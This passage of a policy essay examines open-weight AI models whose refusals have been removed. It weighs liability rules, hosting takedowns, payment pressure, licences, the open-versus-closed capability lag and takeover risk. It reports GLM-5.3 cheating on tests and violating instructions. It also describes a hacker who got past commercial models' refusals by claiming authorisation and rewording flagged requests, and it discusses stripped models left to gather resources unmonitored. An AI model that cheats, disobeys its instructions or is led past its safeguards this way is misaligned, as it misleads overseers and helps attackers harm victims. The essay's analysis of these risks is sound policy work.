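The strongest objection is that no known training method stops a determined modifier from removing a language model's refusals, whereas a manufacturer can put a guard on a saw. A court could not reasonably fault Meta for failing to use a safeguard that doesn't exist. It could ask whether the developer should have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, tested a stripped copy before release, or kept the weights private. The claim would then be that releasing the model was careless, and the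 outcome would depend heavily on the model. OpenAI could defend gpt-oss by pointing to its tests of the worst-case version. A developer that released something like GLM-5.3 without such tests would find the release harder to defend.

Strict liability, which would make a developer pay for damage however careful it had been, could prevent releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a release is worth $30 million to the developer and $500 million to everyone else who uses the model, but has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the release is worth making. A strictly liable developer would weigh that $100 million against only its own $30 million and keep the weights private. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. If only the modifiers were liable, and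 they had almost no money, the developer would release the model even if it were worth nothing to anyone else.

Ramakrishnan expects that the threat of lawsuits will also make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks. OpenAI's worst-case tests are an example of research that could be lost, since a claimant could use them as proof that the company knew what modifiers might do. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that government or independent experts should check developers' safety work in advance.

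A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy raises a general concern about suing AI companies over the design of their software. Juries may wrongly conclude that a safer design was feasible, and insurers may then refuse to cover AI companies at all. The richest companies could bear the risk themselves, but their smaller competitors might not survive. This could leave only the largest companies willing to release open weights.

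Hacker and Holweg would divide liability according to what caused the harm. If the original model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer is liable. If only the modified version does so, the modifier is liable, and if both contributed, the victim can sue either for the full amount. This works well when a company's fine-tuning makes a chatbot discriminate against certain customers, because the developer and the modifier are both known and a test can show where the fault arose.

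Comparing outputs to assign liability works badly for models whose refusals have been removed. Suppose the original model explains how to attack a browser in 5% of cases and the modified copy does so in 95%. The comparison would put most or all of the blame on the hobbyist who removed the refusals, even though the original developer gave the model its skill at attacking browsers. The hobbyist would then owe damages they can't pay. However, Hacker and Holweg think a developer may also be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse.

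Holding developers liable for careless releases seems the most defensible compromise, because they could still publish models whose worst modified versions are tolerable. It would also be the main way for a lawsuit to affect hobbyists' copies, though by keeping the most dangerous weights out of circulation rather than by making safeguards harder to remove from open models.

### Proposals for regulating modifiers

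Williams and colleagues would put the main burden on original developers, through regulation more than through lawsuits. When governments require developers to assess the risks of their models, they think developers should also consider how others might modify them and add safeguards where this is feasible. Other possible duties they list are vetting people before letting them fine-tune a model, monitoring what they do, and revoking access from those who break the rules. They acknowledge that many of these measures are impractical for open models.

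They would have governments issue voluntary guidance for modifiers now, watch for actual harm, and impose binding duties only if the other measures prove insufficient. The duties would apply to anyone who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the result might be unacceptably dangerous. That person would have to register with a regulator and show that the modified model was safe enough, for instance because it had new safeguards or ran only in a restricted environment. Most companies that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes would have none of these duties.

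Williams and colleagues also suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that the model would not be unacceptably dangerous even without its safeguards. This would reward developers for running tests like OpenAI's. It would also spare hobbyists who remove safeguards from weak models to write fiction, and let a regulator concentrate on the few models where removing them matters.

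Hacker and Holweg would judge modifications by their possible consequences as well as by the computing power used. A modifier would carry out a short structured review of whom the change might harm and how, and would become a provider if either the computing threshold or the review indicated a major risk. Deliberately removing a model's refusals would normally make the modifier a provider. Eventually, modifiers who made substantial changes would have a lighter set of duties in place of a provider's full set, centred on a risk evaluation before release. Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary public archive of original models, so that a court could test whether a fault existed before the modification. If a developer had not deposited its model, a new law could presume that the fault was the developer's unless the developer proved otherwise.

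An archive would add little for open weights, since anyone can already download the original. The review is more useful, because it would catch companies that fine-tune carelessly and give regulators grounds to act against firms that sell unrestricted access. Neither proposal solves the problem of anonymous uploaders. To make the thousand or more people who publish stripped models register, a regulator would first have to identify them, and those who ignored the rule would be the ones it most needed to reach.

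## Hosting sites, payment companies and licences as indirect pressure

A regulator may never identify an anonymous uploader, but the uploader still needs a site to store and distribute the model. This dependence is where premise 4 of the open-weight objection is most open to challenge. Model hosts, payment companies and companies that rent out computers all have customers and assets, so market pressure could reach modifiers through them. So far this has happened mainly with sexual images of real people. Hosts have left most safety-stripped language models alone, and models removed from one site often reappear on another.

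### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, as Stokel-Walker reports. Before uploading anything, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the site's terms with commentary. Hugging Face can delete content and close accounts, and the policy lets it moderate further kinds of content as the technology changes. It could therefore ban models whose safeguards have been removed. Currently, a missing safeguard doesn't by itself break the rule on cyberattacks, because someone may have removed it for another purpose.

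In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it as stripped "for offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. In the uploader's own tests, this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader had updated one of the remaining models within the previous few days, so they had evidently kept working after the removal.

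A rule about what a model is designed for depends heavily on what the uploader writes. Someone who modifies a model can delete a few words from its title without making the weights any less dangerous. Hugging Face also doesn't seem to apply the rule consistently. Another uploader's GLM-5.3 copy was still on the site with a description calling it "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it removed one such model and kept others.

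Hosting sites sometimes act on complaints. In July 2025, reporters sent Hugging Face links to models that made sexual images of celebrities, which the site's policy forbids without the person's consent. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some of the models but left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A year later, the watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman on request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

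Hugging Face acts much faster when a file attacks the person who downloads it. When a campaign to steal passwords and keys began in November 2026, the site disabled 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). It also disabled five models after a researcher found malware in them. Users had downloaded the models 2,428 times, and one copy was still available on Ollama (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). Part of the difference is that malware is easier to recognise than an uploader's intentions. Another reason is that malware harms Hugging Face's own users, who would leave if the site were unsafe, whereas a stripped model mostly endangers people who don't use the site.

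Stripped models are such a small part of what Hugging Face hosts that the company would lose little business by removing them all. This supports the optimists, since even modest pressure might be enough to get them removed. But the customers who pay Hugging Face have little reason to apply that pressure.

### Whether Nvidia would be a more careful owner

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the site's revenue (Stanciuc, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026). That implies revenue of roughly $150 million. The sale has not closed, but is expected to in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's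 $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

Nvidia has more to lose. It is the world's biggest company by market value, so it could pay damages that would ruin Hugging Face, and victims would have more reason to sue it. If courts were willing to hold hosts responsible for uploads, Nvidia would have to take the risk of lawsuits seriously.

Having a rich owner may not be enough to make a hosting site remove harmful software. Microsoft owns GitHub, which still hosts the one-command program for removing refusals and the applications in 10a Labs' count, including the malicious ones.

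Nvidia's other interests also favour leaving models up. It sells the chips on which people run open models, and Huang has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models "from every model builder". He lists safety among the things Nvidia could help improve on the site, but gives no policy on stripped models. The competition inquiry is another reason to leave models up. Nvidia has released more than 500 models of its own on Hugging Face, so a rival could accuse it of favouring its own products whenever the site deleted someone else's. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes a wider antitrust investigation of Nvidia that has already lasted years, so Nvidia has good reason to avoid such accusations.

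Nvidia would probably make Hugging Face respond faster to a scandal. A general ban on models stripped of their safeguards seems unlikely unless a serious attack or a new law makes them riskier or more expensive to host.

### How payment companies changed Civitai

Payment companies have done more than lawsuits or customers to change what a model host allows. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, earned money from memberships and from "Buzz", a currency users spent on generating images. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

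These concessions failed. On 20 May Civitai announced that its card processor was cutting it off, and that users would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start memberships by card. Days later it banned all models designed to reproduce the likeness of a real person. Civitai told users that the ban was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", 404 Media reported. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that new laws in the United States and Europe also contributed to the ban.

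Civitai changed its rules within weeks, but the models remained available. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord as soon as they saw restrictions coming, and Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the archive ended up on Hugging Face. The models that Transformer's reporters complained about in July 2025 came largely from this effort.

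Civitai earned its income from other services rather than from selling the models themselves. When payment processors threatened that income, Civitai restricted what people could upload in order to protect it. In principle, the same threat could work on Hugging Face or any other host that takes card payments. It would probably be weaker against Hugging Face, whose large business customers can pay by bank transfer.

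Harm only partly explains why payment companies singled out sexual content. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* says the companies have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, and have recently also pushed sites to remove games that were offensive but did not actively harm anyone. The companies also faced political pressure. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that in 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to refuse service to sellers of tools for nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The attorneys general complained that some sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their pages.

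The companies had not always been so strict about AI. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that the payment company Stripe refused to serve the adult industry but processed payments for sites that produced sexual images of people without their consent. A firm may not enforce a strict policy until somebody draws attention to a particular customer.

Few of these conditions hold for a language model that helps with fraud or cyberattacks. It produces no shocking picture, its victims rarely learn that anyone used it, and novelists and security testers can defend it. Attorneys general could write a similar letter about hacking tools, and payment companies might well drop a firm that openly sold one, but they could do little about a hobbyist who charges nothing. Among businesses built on stripped models, erotic role-play services are probably the most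 exposed, because they have paying customers and offer the kind of content that payment companies already dislike. A service that helps hackers could avoid payment companies by asking for cryptocurrency.

### What licences can do

A model's original developer can set conditions on how people use and alter it, but Z.AI set almost none for GLM-5.3. It released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies provided they keep the copyright notice. The licence doesn't prohibit someone from removing GLM-5.3's safeguards and offering the altered model to criminals, though doing so may be illegal.

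Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter. Users must follow an acceptable use policy that bans crime and, in recent versions, deliberately removing safety measures. Anyone who passes on a modified copy must pass on the terms too. If a user breaks them, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

Only Meta can enforce these terms, because someone defrauded with the help of a Llama model stripped of its safeguards is not a party to the licence. Meta would have to identify whoever removed the safeguards and show a loss from the misuse of a model it gives away for free. Sending the host a copyright notice would be cheaper. Hugging Face accepts such notices, but ConductAtlas notes that if the uploader formally disputes one, the complainant has 14 business days to take legal action. Meta might then have to sue a hobbyist over a single file, and it could lose, because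 whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 after someone leaked its first Llama model, which it had intended only for approved researchers, but the leaked weights kept circulating. No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals, though Meta could find most of the repositories hosting such versions of Llama with a simple search. 10a Labs found more than 3,000 of them, about half of all the repositories of this kind that it traced to Western models.

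A developer has little commercial reason to enforce its licence. It releases weights largely to attract people who will build on them, and suing hobbyists would drive those people away while mostly benefiting people outside the company. Business customers also generally prefer permissive terms because their lawyers have less to check. A modifier worried about Llama's licence can start from another model. Chinese models, many of them permissively licensed, grew from 1% of new stripped repositories in early 2024 to around half by mid-2025, although 10a Labs thinks modifiers chose them because they were widely available.

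Restrictive licences have the most effect on firms with legal departments. A bank will usually obey a rule against removing safeguards, but it would rarely want to remove them anyway. The rule may be more useful against a company that sells unrestricted access under its own name, since the model's developer could identify the company and a cloud provider could cite the breach as grounds for dropping it. A licence affects anonymous modifiers only if a hosting site is willing to enforce it.

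### Whether takedowns work

Image models provide the best evidence on what happens after a removal. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 models across eight sites that uploaders advertised for purposes the sites' policies prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. About 41% also appeared on another site, and about 12% were still available through an archive site after their original host had banned them. Many models moved to that archive on 24 April 2025, one day after Civitai tightened its policy.

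*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a 4chan board where people exchange sexual deepfakes. Of the models that users shared through one archive, 63% had been deleted by their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. The researchers collected only working links, so the sample excluded models that had disappeared entirely. The figure shows that many models people still want remain available after deletion, but it is weak evidence of how often deletion succeeds.

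The archive in *Monet* stores descriptions and links, while the files are hosted on other sites. Wang, Xu and Lin also attribute the copying between sites largely to the sites themselves. A model that outlasts a ban may therefore depend on a second host that has not been asked to remove it, or has ignored the request. Each removal would be more effective if hosts shared lists of banned files. A modifier could evade simple matching by changing a file slightly, but volunteers who move thousands of models at a time would have to change every file.

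Language models seem somewhat less widely copied between hosts. Lin and colleagues looked for Hugging Face models on other sites and couldn't find two-thirds of them, so a newcomer would have had trouble finding those models if Hugging Face had deleted them. Many would still exist as quantized copies in other Hugging Face accounts, so the company would have to remove those copies too.

Removing the three largest repackaging accounts in 10a Labs' count would, by a rough calculation, reduce the average from 2.4 compressed copies per stripped original to 1.1. Many less popular models would then have no compressed copy, but the popular ones would keep several because smaller repackagers convert them too.

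The second-largest repackager's profile and its 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting data. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere but doesn't count them, so nobody knows whether the loss made stripped models noticeably harder to get.

Ollama may be a better place to intervene than Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications 10a Labs counted, mainly because developers can install it from Ollama's registry with one command. If Ollama dropped that family, the installation instructions for many of these applications would stop working. A competent developer could point the application to another source in a few minutes, but many users are not developers, and some would give up.

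Takedowns can't reach copies on private computers, but models go out of date quickly, so those copies matter less over time. A criminal with last year's stripped model has a much weaker tool than one with a stripped GLM-5.3. If hosts blocked stripped copies of each powerful new model in its first weeks, they would keep many people on older ones, even without deleting the old files. Hosts would need to act quickly, because announcing a ban in advance, as Civitai did, gives volunteers time to save everything.

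### Cloud providers and the largest models

The most capable open models are too big to run on most home computers. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it needs at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most hobbyists and small criminal groups would have to rent these chips. The rental company knows who pays the bill, can close the account and has far more to lose than the customer.

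A company that rents out computers often doesn't know what its customers are running on them. Businesses rent computers on the understanding that the provider won't look through their data, and a model stripped of its safeguards looks much like any other large file. The provider could check files against a list of known stripped models, but a customer could get past a simple check by encrypting the file before uploading it.

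Companies that run models for their customers choose which models to offer and receive every request, so they have no such excuse. Civitai's image generator once depended on a company of this kind, OctoML, which used Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML's executives had said some of the images the company was generating "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies tightened their controls after journalists exposed this. Other providers are less careful, and Wang, Xu and Lin found two that together offered programmers 3,930 of the prohibited image models.

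Pressure on cloud providers would not affect most stripped models. About 41% of those in 10a Labs' count have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. But it would affect the models most able to help with a serious cyberattack, because their users have to pay by the hour to run them. This leverage will shrink as smaller models improve, because a capability that needs a rented data centre this year may run on a desktop computer in a year or two.

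## What this implies for market-based optimism

Even if hosts and cloud providers made stripped models harder to get, many copies would remain. This barely weakens the modest claim that markets will make most AI in use aligned, but it directly challenges the more ambitious claim that, because of markets, no AI capable of great harm will be unaligned.

### Most AI, or all dangerous AI

The evidence on stripped models is consistent with the modest claim. They make up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face, and even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 4%. About a thousand people publish stripped models, while Huang counts more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators on the site. Companies that weaken a model by accident are a bigger threat to the claim, because some of them serve millions of people. But their customers care whether the model is reliable,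 and lost refusals are cheap to restore. Barnett's argument that customers will shape the values of future AIs is mostly about AI of this ordinary kind, so the objection does little to weaken it.

A single counterexample refutes the ambitious claim, and the stripped copies of GLM-5.3 already provide one in cybersecurity. An optimist could still make the weaker claim that markets will keep the risk of a catastrophe low. Whether that is true depends on how the harm adds up.

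### What fewer unaligned copies would achieve

Suppose people run a million AI deployments, 10% of them are unaligned, and each unaligned one does $1,000 of harm a year through small frauds. The harm totals $100 million a year. If market pressure cuts the unaligned share to 0.5%, the total falls to $5 million. An optimist could fairly call that 95% reduction a success, even though 5,000 unaligned deployments remain.

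Now suppose those 5,000 are stripped copies of a capable model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. Halving the number of copies still leaves 22%. Cutting it by 95%, to 250, lowers the chance to 2.5% a year, which comes to about 22% over ten years.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the formula unrealistically assumes that every copy is equally dangerous and that owners act independently.

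Owners have very different intentions. If ten of the 5,000 copies each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest had none, the overall chance would still be about 40%, and removing the 4,990 harmless copies would not lower it. Market pressure works best on people with customers and assets, who rarely plan attacks, so it could remove most copies without reducing the danger much.

The copies aren't independent either, because they share the abilities of the model they came from. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model can carry out the attack, and that if it can, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The average chance per copy is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to 9.9%, because nine times out of ten the model can't carry out the attack. Halving the number of copies then reduces the chance only to 9.2%. So the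 simple formula probably overstates the risk, but it also overstates the benefit of reducing the number of copies. Whether the model can do the damage matters more than how many copies there are, and that ability depends largely on what the developer releases.

### Alexander's argument for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reason not to panic. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, he writes, so hobbyists aren't undoing a solution that the big companies already have. If the companies do solve alignment, their closed models will still be about six months ahead of the best open ones. During those six months, aligned AI could warn people of the danger, prepare for it and work out a strategy. Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage afterwards too.

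He also thinks that people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. He was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to be open. At the time, he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with an open model become a frontier laboratory.

Misuse of AI by people worries him more, but he expects governments to deal with it. In his view, the public resists paying anything to prepare for a disaster, then overreacts after the first small one. He therefore thinks campaigning for early action is worthwhile only when waiting for that first "foreshock" would be too late. Takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win in a single move.

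Hacking does not meet the test because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, Alexander is confident that the government would act long before the internet collapsed. He thinks the same of bioterrorism, though less comfortably. The median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one, and AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to make the government ban everything.

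Alexander concludes that people worried about AI should state their prediction honestly and save their political capital for preventing AI takeover. Customers, insurers and courts play almost no part in his argument. He expects open release to prove unsustainable and governments to end it. So even if he is right, his argument supports optimism about the outcome rather than about markets.

### How long closed models stay ahead

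Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers compare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch's cybersecurity index, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

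| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo (best American open model) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability, average of the leading open models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
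| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Alexander's figure of a six-month lag is reasonable for cybersecurity but generous for general ability. Open models do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

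An open-weight model can be further behind closed models in a particular field than it is overall. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Yet *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, soon did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, a gap of about five months. AISI thinks the lag has broadly held since July. But closed models improved so much in the spring that a steady lag still gave the public access to far more dangerous abilities by the end of the year.

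Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so release dates probably understate the lead. The models people can run without data-centre chips are also further behind than the best open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year.

Price weakens the case for market-based optimism because open-weight models can be cheaper for attackers to use. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

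Alexander is right that hobbyists can't push the frontier forward, because they can't afford to train a leading model. But people can get more out of a model without improving its weights. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe spending more than $100,000 on experiments using GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Once they had a working set-up, each successful attack cost about $1,000. A criminal group could make a similar investment.

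### Whether defenders can use the lead

The lag between closed and open models helps defenders only if they finish patching before it ends. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software, the maker takes 60 days to fix it, and hospitals take another 90 days to install the fix. If the lag is six months, hospitals finish about a month before an open model can find the same flaw. If the lag is 93 days, they are exposed for 57 days. A hospital that updates its software once a year may be too late in both cases.

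The record in cybersecurity is better than this might suggest. Defenders made good use of their head start with Mythos Preview. Saxe observes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders had been far faster to fix the bugs frontier models discovered than attackers had been to exploit new ones. Saxe therefore wants defenders to get the best models sooner, even if some attackers get them too.

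However, fixing a flaw can also reveal it. In Ament, Edelman and Barry's experiments, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and worked out how to attack the current version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, once within 12 hours. The resulting web page could read files from a visitor's computer. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Still, the more flaws aligned AI finds and fixes, the more clues it leaves for anyone with a capable open model, unless developers deliver fixes much faster or keep them private until they can ship them.

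Software companies can speed up their releases, but many of the organisations attackers target can't react as quickly. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Biology is the hardest case for Alexander's argument. In Anthropic's reply to the industry's open letter, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced covid vaccines. If defence takes two years, a six-month lead covers a quarter of that time. A warning would let the work start earlier, but aligned AI would also have to make the work much faster. Amodei thinks developers should test for this danger before release rather than assume it is present or absent.

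### Waiting for a first disaster

Alexander's argument also depends on a small disaster coming before a large one. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI might become capable of helping with a large attack before anyone attempts a small one.

On a rough calculation, the chance of a warning depends heavily on how often attempts occur. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If attempts came once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in those three years would be about 45%, so the world would more likely than not get no warning. If they came once a year, the chance would be 95%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone will get people's attention.

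Events in autumn 2026 have begun to test the part about hacking. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that marked the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Days later, news broke that hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert takes the strain on the people who respond to cyberattacks as a sign that the system was working.

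These events are close to what Alexander had in mind, but they can't be clearly attributed to open-weight models. Defenders as well as attackers find vulnerabilities, and the victim of an attack can seldom tell whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no model at all. If the public doesn't know open models were involved, it has no particular reason to demand a ban on them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly excluded open models when The Next Web described it.

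Even a government that did react could only stop future releases; it couldn't recall the model behind the first disaster. This may be tolerable for hacking, since old models gradually lose their advantage. But a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would stay dangerous until there was a defence against the virus.

### Misuse and models with goals of their own

Removing refusals makes misuse easier, but how much easier depends on how much misuse the refusals were preventing. In cybersecurity, they may have been preventing surprisingly little. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus flagged nine, and each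 time he reworded the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell a security test from a crime without knowing the user's intent.

Closed models still posed one obstacle to attackers. Saxe points out that their providers log what customers do, so attackers risk exposing their methods and targets, whereas a private copy of an open model leaves no such record. Attackers gain this privacy even if they leave the open model's refusals in place. Refusals matter more in biology. According to Alexander, Claude Fable was so cautious that it refused ordinary biology questions, so an equally knowledgeable model without refusals would give a would-be poisoner much more help.

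Refusals are responses to what people ask for, so they do little to restrain a model that pursues its own goals or otherwise misbehaves without being asked. A model can also have this tendency before anyone alters its weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 cheated and violated its instructions. Cheating on a test is very different from seeking power, but nobody requested this misbehaviour, people could download the model, and removing its refusals would neither cause nor fix the problem.

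Stripping a model's refusals could still make loss of control somewhat more likely. Crude fine-tuning to remove them may cause broader misalignment, though careful edits seem to leave most of a model's character unchanged. Someone could also tell a stripped model to acquire money and computing power for itself, then leave it running without the original developer monitoring it. Although a person would have supplied the goal, the model might be just as hard to stop as one that developed the goal itself.

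On balance, stripping refusals raises the risk of misuse much more than the risk of a takeover, so the objection is weaker against an optimist who cares mainly about takeover. If market pressure fails to give the leading closed models good goals, those models will probably become dangerous before open ones do, because they are months ahead. If it succeeds, the closed models may be able to contain weaker open ones, which is the most convincing part of Alexander's argument.

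### If market pressure ended open release

Market pressure could also answer the objection by discouraging developers from releasing models that modifiers could make dangerous. Developers facing lawsuits or high insurance premiums might keep their most capable weights private or filter their training data. This would work only if nearly every capable developer did it, since modifiers can start from the best open model, whoever released it.

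American pressure alone would achieve little at present. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is 84 days behind the best Chinese one. If every American developer stopped publishing weights, the most capable open model would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only Chinese developers stopped, people who modify open models would lose about three months of progress.

Chinese developers, though beyond the reach of American courts, do sometimes filter their data. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Even so, K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The filtering may have weakened it, but not enough to make it safe, probably because so much of hacking is ordinary programming skill.

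Closing the models would also take away benefits. The fullest account of these is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition lowers prices for everyone. They also cite control over data, outside scrutiny of models, freedom from dependence on one supplier, and defenders' need for models comparable to those attackers use.

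They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Most of these benefits don't require anyone to publish the most dangerous weights. The signatories themselves recommend efficient, specialised models for everyday work, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". A startup that sorts invoices loses nothing if the model that is best at attacking browsers stays private. The argument about defence is stronger, because a defender needs a model about as capable as the attacker's. Vetted access to closed models can meet that need, but not in time for everyone, as Hugging Face found when it was under attack.

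Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips or computing power, or build products on other people's models. Anthropic, the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, was left defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors. This is roughly what would happen if American developers closed their models and Chinese developers did not, because smaller firms would have fewer models to choose from and attackers would have as good a model as before.

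Keeping a model's weights closed therefore makes sense only if the model could cause a catastrophe with its safeguards removed, and only if developers in other countries keep such models closed too. Market pressure can't bring this about, because a developer with no assets within reach of foreign courts has little to fear from them. Anthropic proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and academia. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons, since they would threaten China as well.
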